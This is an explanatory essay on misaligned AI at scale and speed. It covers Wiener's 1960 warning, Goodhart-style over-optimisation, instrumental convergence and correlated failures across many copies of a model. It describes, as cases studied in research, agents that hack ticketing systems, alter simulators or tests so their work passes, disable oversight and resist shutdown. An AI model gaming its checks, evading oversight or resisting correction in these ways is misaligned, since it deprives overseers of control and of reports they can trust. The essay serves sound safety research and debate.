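# Misaligned AI at scale and speed, compared with the harms AI does today

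## What do misalignment, scale and speed mean here?

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which harms to address first. Some fear a catastrophe for humanity, caused by a system that pursues the wrong goal, runs in a great many copies and acts faster than anyone can correct it. Others would start with harms that are already happening, such as lost jobs, autonomous weapons and chatbots that give dangerous advice. The disagreement became a public dispute in 2023, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener had set out the argument about catastrophe in 1960, using machines that learned to play checkers as an example.

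### The main terms

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues a goal other than the one its makers or users intended. *Misuse* is harm that a system does because a person directs it to. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes an imagined case in which someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and the system breaks into the ticketing computer to get seats that other people already hold. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.) The break-in is misalignment rather than misuse because the customer wanted the system to get seats honestly, though they never thought to say so, and it pursued seats by any means.

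If the customer instead tells the system to break in, this is misuse, because the system does what its user wants and the user is the problem. If the system books the right film for the wrong evening because it misread the date, it has the right goal but has made an error.

Mistakes and misalignment need different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. A more capable system would make fewer mistakes like this. But greater capability would not stop a misaligned AI from stealing tickets, and would make it better at stealing them. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other ordinary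 engineering practices work well when there is no adversary.

The boundaries of misalignment are less clear than the ticket example suggests. Shah and colleagues say a misaligned system must cause harm "knowingly", but they count even an instinctive bias picked up in training as knowing. They also point out that a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a looser test, counting a system as aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. This test doesn't settle how to classify a system when its designers and users want different things.

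An *AI agent* is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A chatbot that only recommends a film is not an agent in this sense, but a system that also books the seats is. A *proxy* is a measurable target that a system is trained or told to pursue in place of what people want. For example, a company that wants a helpful chatbot may train it to earn high user ratings, which it can also earn through flattery.

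*Scale* means how many copies of a system run, and how many people and decisions they reach. A chatbot that is wrong about a drug may repeat the error to everyone who asks, while a doctor who makes the same mistake endangers only their own patients. *Speed* means how fast a system acts, how fast its effects spread and how fast AI itself improves, relative to how fast people can respond. A trading program can place a thousand orders before its owner has read the first, and a false story can travel round the world overnight. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate research, including the research that improves AI, and that the resulting feedback loop would leave people very little time to notice problems and react.

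*Correction time* is the time people need to notice a failure, decide what to do and stop it. It may be a second or two for a driver and some years for a legislature. Speed is dangerous only relative to correction time, so even a slow machine can do a lot of damage if its owners are slower to correct it.

*Catastrophic harm* means harm on the order of a million deaths or more, up to human extinction. Thresholds vary between sources. Shah and colleagues write of "severe harm", enough to significantly harm humanity, without giving a number, and surveys of experts set their own thresholds. *Present-day harm* means documented harm from AI systems. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a large expert assessment, lists invented information, faulty code and misleading medical advice among the failures of current systems.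 It adds that agents could make such failures worse because people have less chance to step in before the harm occurs. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the same assessment, also reports early signs of falling demand for entry-level workers in creative professions.

Misalignment describes a harm's cause, catastrophe describes its size, and "present-day" describes its date and the evidence for it, so the two sides of this comparison are not exact opposites. A chatbot may be misaligned today in a way that hurts a few people, and a future catastrophe may come from misuse rather than misalignment. A system that takes over a clerk's job may be doing exactly what its makers and buyer intended.

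### Norbert Wiener's article of 1960

Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was known for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces warnings about machines from the writers Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920) through the computer scientist Alan Turing (1951) to Wiener, who located the danger in the purpose that people give the machine. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts that he had already drafted an essay for the *New York Times* in 1949, never printed, predicting that machines would do what people ask and not what people ought to ask.

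In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) connected this point about purpose to one about time. He disputed the common argument that because nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, its makers can change its course whenever they like.

Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored each legal move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained or lost and freedom of movement, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of earlier games for the weights that best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. But the score was a proxy for winning, and Wiener saw that the program was clumsy in the endgame, because it kept using a strategy suited to a crowded board when few pieces were left.

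Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but he questioned whether they would do so in time. If understanding takes longer than the machine needs to finish its task, people's criticism will come too late to be useful, just as a driver can brake too late to avoid hitting a wall. This can happen with a machine that is faster than people but no smarter. Wiener concluded that human understanding of a machine should develop in step with the machine's performance, though this is hard to achieve.

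Wiener's other main point is that control requires information as well as a means of acting. A switch is useless to someone who does not know when to use it. Wiener compared two medical conditions. A paralysed patient cannot stand up because he cannot move his muscles. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up either, because he gets no signals about the position of his body. The operator of a machine that handles data too fast to follow is like the second patient. The sorcerer's apprentice, in the fable Wiener borrowed, has the opposite problem, because he can see the water rising but cannot find the spell that stops the broom.

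Wiener's bottle factory is a less dramatic example than the fable, but a better one. Someone programs the factory for maximum productivity, and it makes bottles until the owner goes bankrupt with an enormous stock that nobody will buy. The machinery isn't intelligent, and nothing in it breaks. Nothing in the story indicates that the owner couldn't have shut the plant down at any time. Output was a proxy for profit, and by the time the owner learned that more output no longer meant more profit, production should have stopped six months earlier.

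Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine needs experience to learn from, but getting enough of it from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity, so its programmers would have to use a war game with rules for what counts as victory. If those rules don't match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points while sacrificing everything else, including national survival. Four years later, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he suggested a more modest use for such machines. He said people should build systems that show what would happen if the button were pressed, and especially when not to press it.

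Wiener's conclusion is conditional, though people who quote it often leave out the condition. He wrote that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A poor goal is tolerable if people can easily correct the machine.

### Arthur Samuel's reply

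Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer set. He thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

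Wiener had partly invited Samuel's reply. He had compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up running the affairs of a duller Roman master, and had written that Butler's catastrophe, the dominance of the machine, was coming nearer. Samuel's reply is fair if the worry is that a computer will develop ambitions spontaneously, since it is hard to see where they would come from.

Even if Samuel is right that a machine has no will, the bottle factory's owner would still go bankrupt, because the factory does what the owner programmed it to do. A machine without a will can also be faster than the person watching it. Samuel may also have conceded more than he meant to with the phrase "subsidiary intentions", because a machine that works out intermediate steps from its main goal can arrive at steps its programmer never considered, such as breaking into the ticketing computer.

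Part of Samuel's reply is also out of date, because it assumed a programmer who specifies intentions in advance. Developers now train their systems, and what a system learns may differ from what they tried to teach. In reinforcement learning, for example, rewards adjust a system's internal settings, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the rewards need not become the system's goal. Even Samuel's checkers program found its own weights for the factors he had chosen.

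Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he had not changed his mind almost twenty years later. In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, said that events had shown the fears to be largely unjustified, and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Two decades in which computers did a great deal of good are real evidence against Wiener's sense of urgency, but weaker evidence about machines that act on their own for long stretches, because there were few of those to observe.

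The two were closer on blame than their tone suggests. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness", and that a humanity outsmarted by its machines would have committed suicide. They disagreed about whether a fault is manageable because it is human. Wiener explained why he doubted it in *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated August 1963. People usually get what they want by going part of the way, comparing the result with what they expected, and turning back if they dislike it. If nobody can inspect the machine until it reaches its final goal, nobody can turn back, and the designer has to foresee every step. Failsafe devices help when someone already understands the danger, as when an engineer designs a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks, but they do very little against a danger that nobody has recognised.

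In the same preface, Wiener describes unemployment from automation as a problem that already existed, so he evidently saw no need to choose between the two worries.

### The steps of the argument

The argument from misalignment to catastrophe works only if four things hold together:

1. **A wrong goal.** The system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended, perhaps a proxy that served well enough in training.
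2. **Enough capability.** The system is good enough at planning and acting to get what it pursues, even when people resist.
3. **Wide reach.** It runs in many copies or controls something on which many lives depend.
4. **Action too fast or too final to correct.** The damage is done within the correction time, or nobody can undo it afterwards.

The bottle factory meets the first and last conditions but fails the third, so the harm is limited to one firm going bankrupt. The war machine has its reach because a government connects it to the missiles. Present-day versions of the argument add that a system could gain reach nobody meant to give it, through *power-seeking*. Money, access and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to acquire them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung extend this reasoning to a system strong enough to dominate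 humanity, which would have a reason to do so because it would remove the people who might get in its way.

Critics raise two objections to that extra link. The first, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power, and that seeking it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a vastly superior system would lose little by seeking it, and that an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure, unlike the goal of having fun tonight, can always use more resources. The second objection is that an advanced AI may have no single goal to maximise, only competing habits that different situations trigger. They reply that such a system could probably still plan, since planning is so useful, and that a system able to plan can see how power would be useful. The first reply depends on the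 system being vastly superior, which the argument assumes from the outset, and the second is a forecast about systems nobody has built. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible, and think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

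## Why could a slightly wrong goal do great harm?

There are two main explanations of how a small mistake in an AI system's goal could cause a catastrophe. In the first, the system pursues a proxy for the intended goal so hard that it uses up other things people value. In the second, it seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, and people lose the ability to stop it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the first explanation doesn't depend on the second, so each needs its own evidence.

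### Goodhart's law

The first explanation builds on Goodhart's law, an adage named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the average waiting time at a hospital is a fair sign of how well the hospital runs. But if managers earn bonuses for cutting that average, they may turn away the patients who take longest to treat, which improves the figure but makes care worse.

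In the mildest form of the problem, the top options score well partly by luck. Suppose a score equals true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally. An option that scores ten points above average is then typically only five points better than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if quality and error both follow a bell curve, a higher score still always means higher expected quality. Choosing options by score then disappoints people without hurting them. Real damage occurs only if the relation between score and quality changes as the score rises, as it did in Wiener's bottle factory once nobody wanted more bottles.

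### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such damage is certain. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always wants more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so past some point nobody can raise one without lowering another. The person gives a robot a proxy goal that counts only some of the features. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, raising the proxy towards the highest level the resources allow.

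A feature left out of the proxy goal adds nothing to the robot's score, so the robot gains by moving resources away from that feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level.

The paper's example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four features, and their squares can add up to no more than 100, so each further gain in one feature requires giving up more of the others. The best possible total is 20, with 5 on each feature. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers might tell the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement. Starting from the best arrangement, it would raise those two to about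 7.1 each and let diversity and well-being drop to zero. This proxy would climb from 10 to 14.1, while the true total would fall from 20 to 14.1.

Leaving something out of a goal does not always cause harm. A platform that began with only 2 on each feature would have gained from the same proxy, going from 8 to 14.1. The loss in the first case is also modest, because the neglected features fall no lower than zero.

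Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem has a much worse conclusion. Wherever the world starts, the true value eventually falls below any level one cares to name. For this to follow, four things have to be true:

- The proxy never changes, and the robot pushes it as far as it will go.
- All the features draw on the same limited resources.
- Extreme trades are bad ones. If anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
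- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough to outweigh everything the robot gains.

The third condition is fairly ordinary. It holds, for instance, if people value each extra unit of a feature less than the last, and economists often make similar assumptions. The fourth depends on what the system can affect. People could live with a platform whose content had no diversity, but not without breathable air. A recommender has no obvious way to use up the air, so the theorem's conclusion about unlimited loss doesn't apply to it, however bad its proxy is.

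In this model, the harm can be prevented in two ways. The first is for the robot to leave every feature the proxy omits as it found it. A gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to make a robot leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for a person to check the world at regular intervals and issue a new proxy containing the features that matter most at that moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for people to react. They add that the robot must not interfere with the updates. The condition on speed echoes Wiener's 1960 warning, which centred on how fast machines act relative to human understanding.

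### Measurements in language models

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation, the point at which optimising a proxy further makes the true result worse. Chatbot developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its scores to improve the chatbot. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used these as proxies, and measured how the true score changed as they raised the proxy score.

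In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell, following the formula

true score = d(a − bd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the starting model would usually write. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The number a is the rate of early improvement, and b determines how soon the proxy's flaws start to lower the true score. The starting model scores zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, although the proxy score keeps rising.

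These values of a and b only illustrate the curve's shape. To reach d = 5, the chatbot would have to write about 200 billion answers to each question. The largest test used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing runs of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of the larger run. Reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself, produced a similar rise and fall with a different formula, d(a − b log d).

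One of their results goes against the idea that more capable systems exploit a proxy more. They compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and expected the larger one to over-optimise faster, but the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both. However, both models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and neither could do much except write text.

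Gao and colleagues also found that more preference data helped, but they found no simple rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the best attainable improvement grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the data or the divergence the developer allows, whichever is smaller. Because logarithms grow very slowly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested in the paper, multiplies the data by 500 but raises the limit set by the data by only about 40 per cent. If a developer allows more divergence than the data can support, the extra optimisation gains nothing and may do harm.

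The rule accounted for about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak score in their experiments. A plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest proxies, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of human judges. Still, developers now have a rough rule for when to stop optimising.

### From a bad answer to a catastrophe

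The worst outcome in these experiments is a bad answer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on a proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose, are harmless. They argue that this will change if a very capable system pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes.

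In one thought experiment, an agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy goal is to have few power cuts and code that passes tests in a simulator. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. There are fewer power cuts, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. The agent is dangerous because it is competent. An agent that acted at random would be much safer, because nobody would accept its code.

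Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about people's wishes a designer must supply to make such an objective safe. The bound is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must pick out. The designer needs more than one because the agent may be unable to bring about any particular outcome. If a given outcome is achievable only one time in a million, the designer needs about a million alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the total for a coding agent might be millions or billions of terabytes, which nobody could supply.

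That figure depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose a system with an arbitrary goal produces results worth about 0.01 on a scale where the best is 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as safe. With the same one-in-a-million chance, the formula then requires only about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, roughly the text of a short novel. Neither set of numbers was measured on a real system, so the theorem shows what would make a safe objective hard to specify, but not that specifying one is hard in practice.

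The proof also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its surroundings. Real developers revise their objectives and can usually patch a flaw once they have seen it. Marklund and colleagues agree, but reply that there are too many possible flaws to rule out in advance. They also note that many deployed systems have stopped learning and no longer explicitly maximise anything, but leave open whether such systems might behave as if they did. A more encouraging theorem of theirs shows that, however little information a proxy carries, some version of it does more good than harm under mild conditions, provided the designer limits how hard the agent optimises. This fits Gao's curve, which rises before it falls.

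*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines how small the initial mistake can be. In its main example, an agent can stay at a useful means or go on to the real goal, which gives a large reward but leaves the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time afterwards. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the agent can reach it once every 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 points per step. If the proxy reward mistakenly gives 5 points per step for staying at the means, the agent scores highest on the proxy by staying there and never going on to the goal. The mistake is small compared with the goal's reward, at only a twentieth of its size, but it is fifty times the average reward per step that the agent could earn by pursuing the goal, which makes the result less surprising.

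Much of the theory compares a system only with the best possible system, which also makes it easy to confuse a disappointing result with a disastrous one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other points of comparison, the value of the world if nobody deploys the system and the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. The second value is usually far lower, because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings and evolved to suit the rest, including the oxygen in the air. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world slightly worse than it would be without the robot. By the paper's definition, a catastrophe takes the world a large part of the way down to the second value, undoing much of what makes it good for people.

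By this standard, most of the decline in Gao's curve isn't harm. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the answers stay better than the starting model's until d passes 10. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the outcome does fall below the starting point, but the theorem requires the more demanding conditions above.

### Why almost any goal might favour power

The second explanation, usually called *instrumental convergence*, goes back to Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom's version, which the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One of these is staying switched on, since no system can book cinema tickets or cure cancer once it is off.

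In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem. They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always takes the course with the highest total reward. Suppose the agent could end up in shutdown, which it can never leave, or in one of three other states behind a door. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six. In the other 18, a patient agent does better to go through the door.

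Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one choice keeps open all the options that another does, possibly after relabelling, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. They defined power as an agent's ability to collect future rewards, averaged over the goals it might have. States with more options usually give more power by this definition, and most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

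The theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly in a world with finitely many states. It also assumes that shutdown is a dead end, while the alternative contains a copy of whatever shutdown offers. "Most" means most ways of shuffling rewards among the states, so the theorem takes no account of how training shapes a system's goals. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

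### Thorstad's objections and the best replies

Thorstad argues that neither the informal argument nor the theorem supports the conclusion people draw from them. To get to catastrophe, AI systems must be likely to seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control of its future. It is not enough that power would be useful to them, or even that many systems would seek some of it. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

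The obvious reply is that Thorstad's other values hold him back, and the argument is about systems that may not share them. Writing a year earlier, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a highly capable system wouldn't have to choose between seeking power and pursuing its goal more directly. Similarly, people need water to stay alive, but they also look after their health in other ways. The two authors also think it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, which is a guess, though not an absurd one.

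Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would threaten nobody. To be dangerous, a system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it overrode every other concern. The known failures of training are far milder. One agent, trained to reduce the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that these were very simple systems, whereas language models understand why such behaviour is wrong. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons.

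This is a good objection to the old picture of a brilliant machine that takes instructions too literally. It is weaker against a system that understands what people want but pursues something else. GPT-4o's reply shows what it says when asked, which may differ from what a system does after long training on a flawed proxy. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of coding agents that altered the tests meant to check their work, though a model that can write software can presumably also explain why that is cheating. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown errors of this kind growing into indifference to human control.

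He then says the theorem is about the wrong thing. It shows that many agents would avoid shutdown, which matters mainly once a system already wants something terrible. Power in Turner's sense is also harmless in itself, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. An agent that liked to keep its options open would not necessarily get rid of people, either. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that getting rid of them could close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

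Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply to Gallow that his results mostly concern single decisions, whereas the dangerous cases involve long series of them. A better reply to his main point is that avoiding shutdown matters even if the system has no plans against humanity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy requires people to be able to change the proxy or switch the robot off. A system that resists this could make a fairly ordinary mistake in its goal impossible to fix.

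One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep in endless variety but never leave. Since Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is sound, giving agents a Dreamland would be an easy solution to the problem. If it fails because a sensible agent would see that the options in Dreamland are nearly identical, then counting states was never a good guide to what agents will do. The theorem is hard to defend against this objection. The informal argument is unaffected, because a system with a definite goal in the outside world has no reason to enter Dreamland.

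Thorstad's last objection is to drawing conclusions from shuffled goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers, but that doesn't mean he might easily have been a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, most shuffled goals favour avoiding shutdown, but we can't infer much from that about a system whose developers trained it to have particular goals.

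The best reply to this has to come from evidence about how AI systems behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite tests in which language models tried to disable oversight or preserve themselves, and say the most straightforward reading is that the models were pursuing convergent goals. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it computes. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár published an extension of the theorem that specifically concerns trained agents. Thorstad doesn't discuss it in detail, though he expects many of his objections to apply to other theorems of this family.

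Thorstad claims that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it won't happen. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't regard it as established either, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. On both views, the answer depends on how training shapes goals, and no theorem about reward functions in general can establish that.

### Do capable models fail consistently?

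Both explanations assume that a system with a wrong goal will pursue it steadily. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined whether models' errors are that consistent. They asked models each question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias, which is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that answer. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. If it picks a different option each time, its error is mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence".

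Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Long attempts also had a larger random share of errors than short attempts at the same question, despite being about equally accurate, so the pattern was not just because hard questions take longer.

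Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards a target. As the models grew, their knowledge of where the target was improved faster than their ability to keep a steady course. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

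The random share of a model's error can rise while the random error itself falls. If total error falls from 40 points to 8 and the random share rises from half to three-quarters, random error falls from 20 points to 6 and systematic error from 20 to 2. Averaging several answers also reduces random error, as Hägele and colleagues showed with o4-mini, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

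The study drew criticism online within weeks. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the study's technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, rejected the complaint that the study assumes a system won't scheme against its makers. He replied that such a scheming system would bring about the same unwanted outcome every time, so its failures would show up as bias.

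That is true if the test measures the outcome the system is pursuing. But a scheming system would have no particular reason to get exam questions wrong. And someone can pursue the same goal by different means, like a chess player who tries a new opening every day but always wants to win. The results are therefore decent evidence about how 2025 models made mistakes on hard tasks, but weak evidence about whether a much stronger system would have a stable goal of its own.

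These results are also weaker evidence against over-optimisation than against power-seeking. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives behind their tasks were not badly wrong. Where an objective is wrong, they expect that error to dominate as models improve, because greater capability removes the other kinds of error. So they think their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

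### Which explanation has better support?

Over-optimisation is better supported. Researchers have produced it repeatedly in experiments, can predict roughly where it sets in, and have proved theorems about it whose conditions can be compared with a real system. But the losses in these experiments were nowhere near catastrophic. The theorems imply a catastrophic loss only if a system pushes a fixed proxy almost to its limit and can use up something people can't live without, and nobody changes the proxy in time.

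The argument from power-seeking has much less support than the one from over-optimisation. Its best-known theorem counts the goals a system could have, but the risk depends on the goals that training produces. The informal argument works only if those goals are more badly wrong than any that Thorstad could find. But power-seeking, unlike over-optimisation, would explain why people might fail to change the proxy in time. Without power-seeking, over-optimisation would cause a catastrophe only if a system did its damage in too many places, or too quickly, for people to correct it.

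## What does scale add to the danger?

More copies of a flawed system do more harm, just as more careless drivers cause more accidents. Copies of an AI model have also had the same training, so an input that misleads one may well mislead the rest, whereas drivers have different faults and rarely all make the same mistake at once. In a *correlated failure*, many systems fail together because they share the same flaw, even if they don't communicate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes correlated failure from cases in which agents influence one another, and warns that it defeats the usual precaution of having a backup, because the backup fails on the same inputs.

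### A million agents

Suppose a million agents each have a 0.1 per cent chance of doing something harmful on a given day. If their failures are independent, the expected number of harmful acts is 1,000 a day. The actual number would vary very little from day to day. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 32. A day with 1,200 harmful acts would practically never happen.

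Suppose instead that a single trigger causes every agent to act harmfully, and that this trigger appears on one day in a thousand. Most days then have no harmful acts, but about once every three years there are a million in one day. The average is still 1,000 a day, but the standard deviation is now about 31,600.

Whether many failures at once are worse than the same number spread over time depends on the harm. If each failure overcharges a customer by ten dollars, the long-run cost is the same either way, and the company can refund it. But some damage grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures. A large country's hospitals might cope with 1,000 extra poisonings a day, but not with a million in one morning.

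A shared trigger is also harder to find in advance. If failures are independent, a developer who watches all the agents will see about 1,000 harmful acts on the first day and can start fixing the problem. With the shared trigger, a month's trial has a 97 per cent chance of finding nothing, and the chance of seeing no harmful acts for 1,000 days in a row is still 37 per cent.

Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, but even a small correlation has a large effect. If the correlation between any two agents' failures is only 0.01, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the standard deviation rises from 32 to about 3,160. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a similar calculation to money. In its model, a company with one agent needs $2,245 in reserve against rare large losses. With 256 independent agents,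 it needs only $153 for each, because they rarely have large losses at the same time. If all 256 share a base model, it needs $782 for each, about five times as much. The result assumes that sharing a base model makes the agents' losses strongly correlated, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it.

A million agents is a small number by current projections. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The capacity estimate uses an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that projected chip production through 2027 could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the best current models,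 or about 1.9 billion running a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. These figures describe what the hardware could support, and Li and Bye warn that data centres may come online late and that there may not be enough work for so many agents. Still, the number of agents can grow a hundredfold without any increase in the number of different models they run on.

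### Monoculture

Companies could try to avoid correlated failure by using different models, as farmers can protect themselves from a crop disease by planting several varieties. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They proved that it can do harm even without a shock, whereas the farming analogy suggests that monoculture works well until a shock arrives.

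Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, one firm after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some errors, or use an algorithm's ranking, which has fewer. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list, and the firm that hires second has to take the second name on it. If that firm had made its own list, its first choice would often still be available, and under the paper's conditions an independent first choice is better on average than the second name on a shared list. They show that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt but that would leave them with worse employees overall. This doesn't happen if the algorithm is nearly perfect, because the firms would then hire the two best people.

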